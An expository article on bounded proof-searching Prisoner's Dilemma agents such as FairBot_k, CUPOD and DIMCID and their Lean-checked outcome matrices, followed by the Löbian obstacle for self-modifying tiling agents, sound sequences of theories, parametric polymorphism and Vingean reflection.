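*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a Lean library of nine programs with bounded proof searches. The library has an outcome theorem for each of the 45 possible pairs, counting each program's match against itself. The researchers wrote these proofs by hand and Lean checked them. They then built an automated pipeline that turns a description of a strategy in ordinary language into an outcome theorem verified by Lean. The pipeline proved 40 of the 45 theorems again without help. Lean had already verified those theorems, so the new proofs add little evidence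 that they are correct, but the result suggests that analysing further agents could take little effort.

It is unclear from the abstract whether the library proves the bounded Löb theorem or assumes it. If the library assumes it, Lean has only conditionally checked the outcomes of matches such as FairBot_k against itself. The outcome of FairBot_k against DefectBot is unaffected, because it requires only soundness. Levine's phrase "bespoke proof calculus" probably refers to this paper, but it does not settle the question, because a calculus can include Löb's theorem as a rule. The outcomes that depend on Löb's theorem are therefore best treated as conditionally checked in this first library.

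### Twelve programs and 78 pairs

The November 2026 development by Duclaux and colleagues proves the bounded Löb theorem for its proof system S, so its outcomes do not have this problem. It covers twelve programs, all with the same k:

- CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- Four programs that run their opponent instead of searching for proofs. TitForTatBot copies what the opponent does against CooperateBot. DBot does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot. OBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both. EBot defects against any opponent that cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a simulated partner.
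- FairBot_k, CUPOD_k and CIMCIC_k, together with DIMDID_k, which defects if it proves that its own defection implies the opponent's.
- Two "trolls", CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot. Each cooperates unless it proves that its opponent's code is exactly that of the program it targets, CUPOD_k for the first and FairBot_k for the second.

Twelve programs form 78 pairs. Lean has checked the outcomes of 69 of them. For each of the other nine, it has checked a theorem that gives one outcome if a certain search succeeds and another if it fails. The library compiles only if every pair has a theorem of one of these two kinds.

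Three methods settle most of the 69 matches. The simplest uses soundness, which implies that a false sentence has no proof. A search for such a proof fails at every k, so FairBot_k defects against DefectBot. The completeness theorem shows that other searches succeed for large enough k, including FairBot_k's search against CooperateBot. The bounded Löb theorem settles matches such as FairBot_k against itself.

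The matrix agrees with the results Critch and colleagues had proved by hand for matches among FairBot_k, CUPOD and CIMCIC. Solving their open problem about FairBot_k and CUPOD required a fourth method.

### FairBot_k against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBot_k and CUPOD_k play each other and k is large, FairBot_k defects and CUPOD_k cooperates. Exchanging C and D in the code of one program gives the code of the other, which suggests that they act in opposite ways. If they do, FairBot_k must be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a defector. Critch and colleagues warned that the symmetry is imperfect, because the exchange leaves the proof checker unchanged, and a proof about cooperation might be shorter than the corresponding proof about defection.

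Duclaux and colleagues removed the imperfection by designing S so that its two action constants are interchangeable. Swapping the constants throughout a proof in S produces a proof of the sentence with its constants swapped, using exactly the same number of symbols. Each logical step remains valid because the rules of logic treat all constants alike, and the axioms of PA do not mention the constants. The swap reverses the two halves of the extra axiom, which leaves open which constant is 0 and which is 1, but Duclaux and colleagues include the reversed version as an axiom too.

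If a sentence referred to CUPOD_k by its code number, exchanging the action constants would leave that number unchanged, and the new sentence would still be about CUPOD_k. The paper therefore refers to a program by an expression that contains the action constants. The expression uses the smaller of two code numbers, the program's own and its mirror image's, and specifies which action goes where. Exchanging the constants then turns the name of CUPOD_k into the name of FairBot_k. Under the ordinary reading, with C as 0 and D as 1, each name still denotes the intended program.

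The outcome of the match now follows from soundness. FairBot_k searches for a proof of sentence A, "CUPOD_k cooperates with FairBot_k". CUPOD_k searches for a proof of sentence B, "FairBot_k defects against CUPOD_k". The exchange turns A into B.

1. A has a proof of at most k symbols if and only if B has one.
2. Suppose both have one. CUPOD_k then finds the proof of B and defects, which makes A false. But S proves A, and S proves only true sentences, so this is impossible.
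3. Neither sentence has a proof of at most k symbols, so both searches fail. FairBot_k defects and CUPOD_k cooperates.

This confirms the conjecture for every k, not only large ones. Duclaux and colleagues derive it from the more general theorem that any program and its mirror image take opposite actions against each other. The argument also shows that A and B are both true, although neither program can prove its sentence within the limit.

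The solution depends on the exact symmetry of S, whereas Critch and colleagues asked about any proof system that meets their efficiency assumptions. If, in another system, the exchange made proofs c symbols longer, the argument would still rule out proofs of at most k − c symbols, but one of the programs might find a proof within the last c symbols of its search. Duclaux and colleagues therefore claim the result only for S.

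### DIMCID always defects

DIMCID is supposed to defect pre-emptively against opponents that would take advantage of its cooperation. Critch and colleagues set its match against CooperateBot as an exercise marked "easy" (Example 5.3(a)), and a footnote gives the answer as mutual cooperation. This looks right, because CooperateBot never defects, and DIMCID seems to have no way of proving that CooperateBot would defect in response to its cooperation.

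DIMCID defects. In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. DIMCID can therefore prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" by proving that it will not cooperate. Let X be any opponent, p the sentence "DIMCID_k defects against X", and q the sentence "X defects against DIMCID_k".

1. DIMCID_k searches for a proof of ¬p → q, which is equivalent to p ∨ q. By definition, p ↔ □_k(p ∨ q).
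2. Any proof of p becomes a proof of p ∨ q with a few more symbols.
3. If S has a proof of p that is slightly shorter than k, DIMCID_k therefore finds a proof of p ∨ q and defects, so p is true.
4. S can prove step 3 for all large k at once, and the bounded Löb theorem then gives p for all large k.

This argument does not depend on how X behaves. For every opponent, DIMCID_k defects once k is large enough, so it exploits even CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

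The extra symbols in step 2 are easy to overlook. Critch and colleagues allow for them in similar proofs by applying the theorem to proofs of at most k/2 symbols. In the printed version of the refutation, Duclaux and colleagues pass directly from □_k p to □_k(p ∨ q), as if the step added no symbols. A Lean proof about exact lengths has to account for the added symbols.

The mistake was in an exercise with an unproved answer, not in one of the 2022 paper's theorems. The theorems about DIMCID against itself and against CUPOD remain correct, and they rest on the same self-fulfilling argument that refutes the exercise's answer. Readers can follow the refutation without a proof assistant. Formalization probably helped mainly because it required a proof even where the answer seemed obvious.

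It also answers Problem 6. DIMCID_k defects against FairBot_k for large k, so "DIMCID_k cooperates with FairBot_k" is false and has no proof of any length. FairBot_k therefore finds no proof and also defects.

CIMCIC has a similar definition but avoids this problem. A short proof that CIMCIC_k defects would also prove "if CIMCIC_k cooperates, its opponent cooperates". CIMCIC_k would find that proof and cooperate, making the original proof's conclusion false, so soundness rules out such a proof. The mirror image of DIMCID, which cooperates if it proves that its own defection implies the opponent's cooperation, does have the corresponding problem. By the symmetry of S, it cooperates with everyone for large k, including DefectBot.

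### Proving that a search has failed

All nine undecided matches involve FairBot_k or CIMCIC_k, the two programs in the matrix that cooperate only after finding a proof. In each match, the opponent cooperates only because some search fails, and FairBot_k or CIMCIC_k would have to prove, within its own limit, that the search fails.

In its match against FairBot_k, for example, CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly that of CUPOD_k. The code is different, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot_k has to prove in at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search fails. S can easily prove that FairBot_k's code differs from CUPOD_k's, but to conclude that it has no proof that they are the same, S must also prove that it is free of short contradictions. If CupodTrollBot compared the codes directly instead of searching for a proof,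 FairBot_k would cooperate with it for all large k.

When EBot plays FairBot_k, it first runs FairBot_k against DefectBot and then against CooperateBot. FairBot_k defects in the first match and cooperates in the second, so EBot cooperates with it. FairBot_k can cooperate with EBot only if it proves, within k symbols, that its own k-symbol proof search fails against DefectBot.

A failed search of limit k does not always have a certificate, meaning a proof that it fails, of at most k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show this with an "anti-diagonal" program, AntiBot_k, which searches for a proof that it defects against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

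1. Suppose S has a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot_k defects against its copy. AntiBot_k finds the proof and cooperates, so S has proved something false, which is impossible.
2. No such proof exists, so AntiBot_k's search fails and it defects.
3. "AntiBot_k defects against its copy" is therefore true, but S has no proof of it with at most k symbols.

The construction resembles Gödel's sentence that asserts its own unprovability, with a length limit added. The match between FairBot_k and CUPOD_k gives two more true sentences with no proof within the limit. Neither argument applies to CupodTrollBot, whose search concerns a plain fact about two pieces of code. AntiBot shows only that some failed searches lack short certificates.

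Matches like CupodTrollBot's are difficult because of a question about consistency. Let Con_S(n) be the sentence "S has no proof of at most n symbols that derives a contradiction". S proves Con_S(n) for each particular n, but Friedman's and Pudlák's bounds on the length of such proofs don't settle whether Con_S(n) has a proof of about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call this the *bounded consistency problem*.

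If S had a contradiction somewhat shorter than k symbols, any sentence would follow from it in a few more steps, and every search with limit k would succeed. So a proof that one of these searches fails needs only small additions to become a proof that S has no such contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues prove in Lean that if FairBot_k or CIMCIC_k finds the proof it needs in one of the nine matches, then S proves Con_S(k − O(log k)) in k + O((log k)²) symbols. The small terms come mostly from writing out the number k.

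If S has no such proofs for large k, the searches fail and all nine matches are settled. Otherwise, each match still requires its own argument, because a short proof of consistency does not guarantee a short enough certificate. Duclaux and colleagues print the outcomes for failed searches in their matrix but mark these entries as a convention. In all nine entries, FairBot_k or CIMCIC_k defects against a program that cooperates with it.

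One of the nine is CUPOD against CIMCIC, the match in Problem 5. Critch and colleagues had ruled out only the outcome in which CUPOD defects and CIMCIC cooperates. The Lean theorem doesn't rule out any of the other three, but it shows how the agents' proof searches determine which one occurs. If CIMCIC_k finds a proof that its cooperation implies CUPOD_k's, both cooperate. If CIMCIC_k finds no such proof, but CUPOD_k finds a proof that CIMCIC_k defects, both defect. If both searches fail, CUPOD_k cooperates and CIMCIC_k defects.

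### PrudentBot with a single limit

Bounded PrudentBot, written PrudentBot_k here, cooperates if it finds a proof in S that the opponent cooperates with it and another that the opponent defects against DefectBot, each at most k symbols long. Duclaux and colleagues answer Problem 9 by adding this program to their library. Whether PrudentBot_k behaves like the original, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot, depends on the bounded consistency problem.

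PrudentBot_k defects against CooperateBot at every k, because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot and S cannot prove otherwise. FairBot_k defects against DefectBot only because it searches every proof of at most k symbols and finds none showing that DefectBot cooperates. To cooperate with FairBot_k, PrudentBot_k has to prove that this search fails, and its proof can also be at most k symbols long. PrudentBot_k faces the same difficulty against its copy, which also defects against DefectBot only because a search fails.

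The table shows the matches that matter most, with PrudentBot_k's action first. All outcomes hold for large k.

| Opponent | If the required certificate is too long | If it fits within k symbols |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | (D, C) | (D, C) |
| DefectBot | (D, D) | (D, D) |
| PrudentBot_k | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| FairBot_k | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| CIMCIC_k | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| EBot | (D, C) | (C, C) |
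| CUPOD_k | (D, C) | (D, D) |
| DIMDID_k | (D, C) | (D, D) |

Duclaux and colleagues give PrudentBot_k's outcomes against fourteen programs: the twelve in the matrix, DIMCID and PrudentBot_k itself. If the certificates are too long, PrudentBot_k defects against all fourteen, as DefectBot would. Short certificates would let it cooperate with FairBot_k, CIMCIC_k, EBot and a copy of itself. They would also let CUPOD_k and DIMDID_k prove that PrudentBot_k defects, and those two programs would defect in return.

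PrudentBot with unlimited search runs its DefectBot check in PA+1 because PA cannot prove that FairBot's search fails. But S can prove the failure of any particular bounded search, and the open question is only whether a short enough proof exists.

In the library of Duclaux and colleagues, all programs search for proofs in S, so a bounded PrudentBot has no stronger theory to use. A designer could give PrudentBot_k a second theory for its DefectBot check, S plus the axiom that S is consistent. A single proof in this theory would show that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot for all k, and the instance for a particular k would be only about log k symbols longer. The check would therefore succeed for all large k, and S could prove that it does. PrudentBot_k and FairBot_k should then cooperate by the bounded Löb theorem, much as their unlimited versions do by Löb's theorem. The same reasoning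 applies to two copies of this modified PrudentBot.

Giving the DefectBot check a longer search in S should also work, since the consistency proofs have polynomial length. Both repairs are arguments on paper, and the published outcomes do not cover them because they use one theory and one limit for every search. So the bounded consistency problem is an obstacle to one design for a bounded PrudentBot, the one with a single k.

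### Populations of bounded agents

Critch and colleagues were interested in PrudentBot partly because it might drive CooperateBot out of a population, leaving DefectBot without the agents it exploits most easily. They also asked when a population that contains FairBot_k will come to consist of agents that reward cooperation they can verify. Researchers can at least simulate particular populations if they have a matrix of outcomes. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* used its matrix to list the equilibria of the game in which players choose programs, including many cooperative ones that the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma lacks.

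Duclaux and colleagues did the same for eight of their programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, the four that simulate their opponents, FairBot_k and CUPOD_k. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, both players choose FairBot_k with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria. They also simulated 1,000 populations with random starting proportions, in which programs that earned more became more common. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation. CooperateBot survived in 962 of them, because FairBot_k cooperates with it and so does not drive it out. PrudentBot_k was not among the eight programs, so the simulations do not test whether it would drive CooperateBot out.

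Lean checked the outcomes in the matrix, but ordinary software computed the equilibria and ran the simulations. These results involve two of the nine undecided matches, FairBot_k against DBot and FairBot_k against EBot. When the researchers assumed that FairBot_k's searches succeed in those two matches, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still at full defection when the simulation ended.

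## The Löbian obstacle and tiling agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) studies agents that use proofs to decide whether to build a successor or rewrite themselves, rather than to predict another player as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It calls an agent a *tiling agent* if its decision rule approves of building very similar agents with the same goals, so that the pattern can repeat. The most straightforward design for such an agent fails because of Löb's theorem, a failure the paper calls the Löbian obstacle.

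### Acting only on proof

Let G be the sentence "the goal is achieved", and let a stand for "the agent takes action a". Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, states the agent's action criterion as follows, where T is the theory in which the agent searches for proofs:

If the agent takes action a, then it has found a proof in T of a → G.

The sentence a is about the agent's own program, so the program has to contain a description of itself, which quining makes possible.

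The criterion tests whether an action is good enough, not whether it is the best. Slepnev had earlier studied an agent that does compare its options. For each action, it looks for a proof of the utility that would follow, and it takes the action with the highest utility. This agent can fail even at choosing between $5 and $10. If it takes $5, then "the agent takes $10" is false, so "if the agent takes $10, its utility is 1" is true. If the agent proves this implication before it proves the actual utility of taking $10, it takes $5, which makes the implication true. Slepnev constructed a concrete agent that does this with a sound proof system.

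An agent that follows the tiling criterion avoids the problem because it reasons only about the action it actually takes. Its goal can mention utility, for example by requiring a utility of at least 7. But Fallenstein shows that the problem returns for a "meliorizer", an agent that has a fallback action and departs from it only for an action it can prove is better. If the fallback is to take $10, the agent can prove that the fallback would yield 1, and then take $5. So only the weakest form of the criterion avoids this error.

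### Deriving the obstacle

Suppose agent A is deciding whether to build agent B, which has the same goal and uses the same theory T. If A could predict B's action, it could check that action directly. But a successor is most useful when it finds actions its builder has not thought of, so A needs a general argument. The obvious one is that B takes an action only after proving that the action serves the goal, so whatever B does will serve the goal.

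1. T ⊢ b → □(b → G) for each possible action b, because B's program takes no action without such a proof.
2. To approve B, A needs T ⊢ b → G for each b, since it does not know which action B will take.
3. Step 1 would give A what it needs if T ⊢ □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves the implication in step 3 only if it already proves b → G.

So B's checks do not help A. A can use the argument only if T already proves, for every action b on B's list, that the action serves the goal (b → G). This statement is true of a harmful action as long as B never takes it. But B searches the same theory and can find the same proofs, so its criterion permits every action on the list. If B then takes a harmful one, T has proved something false. If A needed T to prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ, T would be inconsistent, because φ could be a contradiction.

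Fallenstein's simplest example of an agent makes this concrete. It has two actions, 0 and 1, and its goal is to take action 1. Suppose B takes action 0 if it finds a proof that permits this, and otherwise takes action 1. A proof that action 0 serves the goal amounts to a proof that B does not take action 0. Therefore

B takes action 0 ↔ □(B does not take action 0).

The statement "B does not take action 0" is thus equivalent to the statement that T cannot prove it, like the sentence Gödel used in the first incompleteness theorem. If T is consistent, B takes action 1, as it should, but T cannot prove that B does so. T together with the axiom that T is consistent can prove it.

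### Three generations

A can approve B if A's theory is stronger than B's. For many goals, A's theory only needs to prove that B's theory is consistent. This is sufficient when b → G is a Π₁ sentence, which asserts that every number passes some mechanical check. If such a sentence is false, some number fails the check, and B's theory can prove that it fails. A consistent theory that contains PA therefore proves no false Π₁ sentences. "The world is never destroyed" is a goal of this kind if a computation of bounded length can determine whether the world survives up to any given time.

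PA+2 proves that PA+1 is consistent, and PA+1 proves the same of PA, so an agent that starts with PA+2 can have successors like these:

| Agent | Theory | Relevant consistency proof | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | PA+2 | PA+1 is consistent | B |
| B | PA+1 | PA is consistent | C |
| C | PA | Only theories weaker than PA, such as IΣ₁ | None that uses PA |

Each agent can prove less than the one before it. If the safety of an action depends on PA's consistency, A and B can prove that the action is safe, but C cannot. Starting with PA+100 would only postpone the problem.

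In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess recent MIRI papers. One reviewer suggested postponing the problem by adding enough axioms for any finite number of generations. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, replies that this helps in a sense but misses the purpose of the research. He explains that MIRI was not planning to run arithmetical agents, for which a large enough number of generations might suffice. It took the failure as a sign that existing models of reasoning do not handle self-reference well. The same reviewer suggested agents that improve one component at a time. Soares answers that MIRI had tried a modular approach and found it did not help.

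The countdown takes a different form if B searches only for proofs of at most k symbols. For each particular k, T proves □ₖφ → φ for every φ, as shown in the discussion of bounded proofs. A can therefore approve a B that uses the same theory if A's search is long enough to find these proofs, which may be much longer than k. The search limit then shrinks from one generation to the next.

### A sequence of theories with no last member

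Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, often called the "waterfall". Each Tₙ contains PA and proves, for every formula φ, that φ holds if Tₙ₊₁ proves it. Since each theory proves that the next is reliable, every agent in the sequence can approve a successor.

Tₙ's axioms refer to Tₙ₊₁, whose axioms refer to Tₙ₊₂, so the definition never reaches a starting point. Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein showed that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition. Stiennon (2013) wrote up their proof in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

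A well-defined sequence can still be inconsistent. Suppose PA could prove that every Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁, and let E be the sentence "at least one Tₙ is consistent".

1. Every Tₙ proves E, because it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and PA can prove this for all n.
2. PA + E therefore proves its own consistency. By E, some Tₙ is consistent, and that Tₙ contains both PA and E.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA + E is inconsistent, so PA ⊢ ¬E.
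4. Every Tₙ now proves both E and ¬E.

So each theory has to prove something about the next for a reason that PA can verify for each individual n but not for all n at once. The theories in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence are consistent if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, but they are unsound.

Yudkowsky's "procrastination paradox" shows why so much trust leads to false conclusions. Each agent in an infinite line can press a button or leave it to the next. Agent n presses the button unless Tₙ proves that a later agent will. Tₙ proves that agent n+1 either presses the button or has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will. Since Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁'s theorems are true, it proves that some agent after n will press the button, so agent n does not. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so nobody presses the button and every theory has proved something false.

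### Fallenstein's sound sequence

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a sequence of sound theories by asking each one to prove less about the next. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines them as

Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)),

where Con(Tₙ₊₁) says that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and ψ(n) says that n does not encode a ZFC proof of a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove ψ(n) for any particular n by checking the number, so Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). PA cannot prove ψ(n) for all n at once, because that would prove ZFC consistent, and so the argument about E does not apply.

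The consistency proof starts from the possibility that ZFC is inconsistent.

1. Work in ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that encodes a proof of a contradiction.
2. ψ(n) is false and PA can verify this, so the extra axiom of Tₙ adds nothing and Tₙ is equivalent to PA.
3. Tₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA+1, Tₙ₋₂ to PA+2, and so on up to T₀, which is equivalent to PA+n.
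4. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent. It therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.
5. Now leave ZFC and suppose that T₀ is inconsistent. ZFC can verify this, so by step 4 it proves its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent.
6. If ZFC is consistent, T₀ is therefore consistent too. So are the later theories, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that it is inconsistent and that it is not.

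Soundness follows at once. The only axiom that Tₙ adds to PA says that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if ψ(n) holds, and Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Agents that use these theories can tile for Π₁ goals, since a proof of the next theory's consistency is enough for them. The argument does not work for a goal such as "someone eventually presses the button", the kind that led the agents in the paradox astray. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) states a more general limit: no computably enumerable sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories exists in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false sentence of the form "there is an x such that every y passes a certain mechanical check". Fallenstein's device therefore cannot be extended so that each theory proves the next one's 2-consistency.

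The theories get weaker along the sequence, since Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁) and Tₙ₊₁ does not. But one standard measure of a theory's strength, its *proof-theoretic ordinal*, eventually stops changing. This ordinal indicates how strong a form of induction the theory can justify. It never increases along the sequence, and ordinals cannot decrease forever, so it is the same for all theories from some point on. Fallenstein conjectures that every theory in the sequence has the same ordinal as PA, but says there had been no time to check this.

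An agent that uses T₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁, but not a copy of itself. Rejecting T₁ because T₀ is stronger would also mean rejecting every sound theory that contains PA, since adding such a theory's consistency as an axiom always gives a stronger theory.

### Parametric polymorphism

Parametric polymorphism gives every generation the same theory. The name comes from programming, where a polymorphic function is one piece of code that works for many types of data. Here one theory works for many values of an unspecified number κ.

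In a simple version, the theory K is PA with a new constant κ and, for every formula φ(κ), the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ means provability in K itself. A version of the diagonal lemma allows K's axioms to refer to K. An agent can thus rely on K's theorems, but only after lowering κ by one.

K is sound whichever natural number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially because they all begin with "κ > 0". If K's theorems are all true when κ is n, then the axioms are also true when κ is n + 1, since they only assert that K's theorems hold for n. The claim follows by induction. This argument uses the notion of truth in the natural numbers, so K cannot prove its own soundness this way.

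The agents also need a goal stated in terms of κ. Let Gₜ(κ) be the statement that no disaster happens during the κ steps starting at step t. Agent A acts at step t and takes an action only if K proves that the action leads to Gₜ(κ). Its successor B acts at step t + 1 and applies the same rule to Gₜ₊₁(κ).

1. If κ = 0, then Gₜ(κ) is trivially true, because it covers no steps.
2. If κ > 0 and B takes action b, then K proves b → Gₜ₊₁(κ), so K's axiom gives b → Gₜ₊₁(κ − 1).
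3. B's action therefore prevents a disaster for κ − 1 steps from step t + 1.
4. If A also proves that nothing goes wrong at step t, it has proved Gₜ(κ) and can build B.

B can approve its own successor in the same way, and so on without end, with every agent using K. Because K is sound for every value of κ, the proofs guarantee that no disaster happens within any finite number of steps, so none ever happens.

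The method needs a goal that is trivially true for κ = 0 and that only a disaster at some definite step can violate. If G does not mention κ, the countdown returns. An agent that acts on proofs of "if κ > 3, then a → G" can approve a successor that assumes κ > 2, which can approve one that assumes κ > 1. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists a note by Fallenstein, "Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism", so at least one published version had a problem of this general kind.

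K also proves nothing about ordinary arithmetic that PA cannot prove. If a theorem of K does not mention κ, replacing κ with 0 throughout its proof makes every new axiom trivial and leaves a proof in PA. The agents keep their strength over the generations, but they start no stronger than C was in the earlier example.

### Is the obstacle real?

Some critics accept every proof above but deny that the obstacle matters. They argue that an agent that acts on its own proofs already relies on its theory being sound, even though the agent cannot prove this. Soundness connects formal sentences with the world, and the theory does not contain that connection. If A relies on proofs in T that it finds itself, it has the same reason to rely on B's proofs in T. These critics therefore think it is a mistake to require A to prove that B is reliable.

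This is right when B hands A a finished proof, because A can check the proof and use its conclusion without Löb's theorem standing in the way. But A has to decide whether to build B before B has proved anything. A's criterion requires a proof in T that building B serves the goal, and an assumption that stays outside T does not help A find one. If A's designer adds the assumption to T as an axiom, the resulting stronger theory, T′, proves that T is sound. A, now using T′, can approve successors that use T but not successors that use T′. The designer could let A use T′ only when it builds successors and T for everything else, but the obstacle would return as soon as those successors needed to use T′ to build their own.

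The critics could instead drop the criterion and program A to accept any successor that acts only on proofs in T. If T is sound, such successors are as safe as A. This design avoids the obstacle, but it replaces A's judgement with the designer's, and only for successors of that exact form. A would have no way to assess a successor that used a different theory, so it would lack the ability that tiling agents were supposed to have.

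A more practical objection is that engineers routinely prove things about programs by choosing ones that are easy to analyse, even though no method can decide every question about every program. An agent could likewise build only successors whose behaviour it can verify, for instance by dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and checking every transition between them. Defenders of the research answer that the obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability. Löb's theorem blocks one specific argument, that a successor is safe because it acts only on proofs of safety, and this argument matters when the builder cannot foresee what the successor will do. Both points seem correct. How much they matter depends on whether useful successors can be made easy to verify, which is not a question of logic.

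People also trust their own future reasoning without proving it sound, which suggests that reasoners who work with evidence and probabilities may never face the problem. One of Open Philanthropy's internal reviewers took this view, and thought it unlikely that anyone would understand practical AI systems well enough to prove strong claims about them. Soares agrees with most of this. He expects advanced AI systems not to be based on logic, and says MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for describing claims about what programs do. But he argues that using heuristics doesn't remove the problem, because a heuristic that approximates a failing method will probably not work well either, and self-reference causes trouble outside logic too. Fallenstein had also argued that an agent that modifies itself billions of times needs far more confidence in each change than ordinary human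 reasoning provides.

The concession considerably weakens the case for the obstacle. By 2016 the two sides mostly agreed that the obstacle concerned agents that require proof, and that real systems would probably not require it. They still disagreed about whether studying the obstacle would lead to a better theory of self-trust.

### Tiling after 2013

Later work has moved away from the original agents. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) adapts a proof that Soares and Fallenstein had published that year to show that meliorizers can tile in environments described by causal graphs with a specific structure. These agents still rely on proofs.

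In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximize expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though Armstrong gave no positive result about when such agents tile. They sketch such results for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it made its observations. This fits the reviewers' expectation that the obstacle depends on the demand for proof. Even without the obstacle, someone still has to prove that the agents approve of their successors.

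### What a proof assistant has checked

The derivation of the Löbian obstacle uses only one substantial theorem, Löb's theorem, which is among the best verified in the field. The rest of the work on tiling agents has not been machine-checked.

| Part of the argument | What it asserts | Level of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Logical core | If PA proves □(b → G) → (b → G), it proves b → G | Checked unconditionally, as a case of Löb's theorem |
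| Limit on each generation | A consistent theory of the relevant kind does not prove its own consistency | Checked unconditionally |
| Agent model | B's program satisfies step 1, and A approves B only on a proof | Paper-only; no formalization found as of December 2026 |
| Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence | The theories are well defined and consistent, but unsound | Paper-only; none found as of December 2026 |
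| Fallenstein's sequence | The theories are sound if ZFC is consistent | Paper-only; none found as of December 2026 |
| Parametric polymorphism | K is sound for every κ, and agents that use it approve each other | Paper-only; none found as of December 2026 |
| Later tiling results | Certain meliorizers and expected-utility maximizers tile | Paper-only; none found as of December 2026 |

A search of Berns's Lean library found no tiling results as of December 2026, though it would be a natural place for them. The agent model should not be hard to add, because the library already has PA's provability predicate. As with FairBot, someone would have to define B as a formula and show that PA proves step 1. Choosing how to represent "A builds B" would be harder. The short derivation does not specify timing, what happens if B finds no proof, or how A's action brings B into existence, and a formal version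 would have to specify all three.

Fallenstein's consistency proof is more demanding, because it depends on what ZFC proves about itself. A variant at the end of the note avoids this by defining ψ(n) to mean that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in T₀, rather than in ZFC. If T₀ were inconsistent, the same countdown as before would make it equivalent to PA+n for some n, so PA+n would be inconsistent too. The variant therefore needs only the consistency of every PA+n, which Lean's logic is strong enough to prove by showing that each theory's axioms are true of the natural numbers.

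## Proposals for Vingean reflection

The sequences of theories and parametric polymorphism both address the broader question of how an agent can trust a successor whose particular choices it cannot foresee. Fallenstein and Soares discuss this question in their report *Vingean Reflection*. As the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains, an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. An agent therefore has to reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

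One of Fallenstein and Soares's examples is the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not have predicted all its moves, since that would have required them to be world-class players themselves, but they knew from its code that it was playing to win. The standard model of a rational agent, which maximizes expected utility, does not allow for this kind of abstract knowledge. To choose its first action by backward induction, such an agent has to compute what it will do in every situation it might face, so its later versions cannot be smarter than the first. Fallenstein and Soares study formal proofs instead because they consider proofs the best available model of abstract reasoning.

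*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) had already described the *suggester-verifier architecture*. The agent has a fallback policy that supplies a default action, such as doing nothing. A sophisticated but untrusted program, the suggester, can propose another action along with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A simple program, the verifier, checks the proof. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise.

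The proposed action might be to install a new agent of the same design. The suggester can justify this by proving three things:

1. The expected utility of installing the new agent depends, in a known way, on what the new agent then does.
2. If the new agent always followed its own fallback policy, the result would be at least as good as the old agent's default.
3. The new agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

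The third seems to follow from the design, since the new agent departs from its fallback policy only when it has a proof that doing so is no worse. But the inference requires a *reflection principle*, a statement of the form "if φ is provable, then φ", for the new agent's theory. An agent that uses ZFC throughout lacks this principle and so faces the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares see an advantage in this, because such an agent also cannot justify leaving its successor to press the button in the procrastination paradox, so it presses the button itself.

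### Higher-order logic inside itself

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a reflection principle in the proof assistant HOL4 (*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, 2015). HOL4's logic, higher-order logic (HOL), allows formulas to quantify over functions and sets as well as individual objects. Every term has a type, such as the natural numbers, the truth values, or the functions from one type to another.

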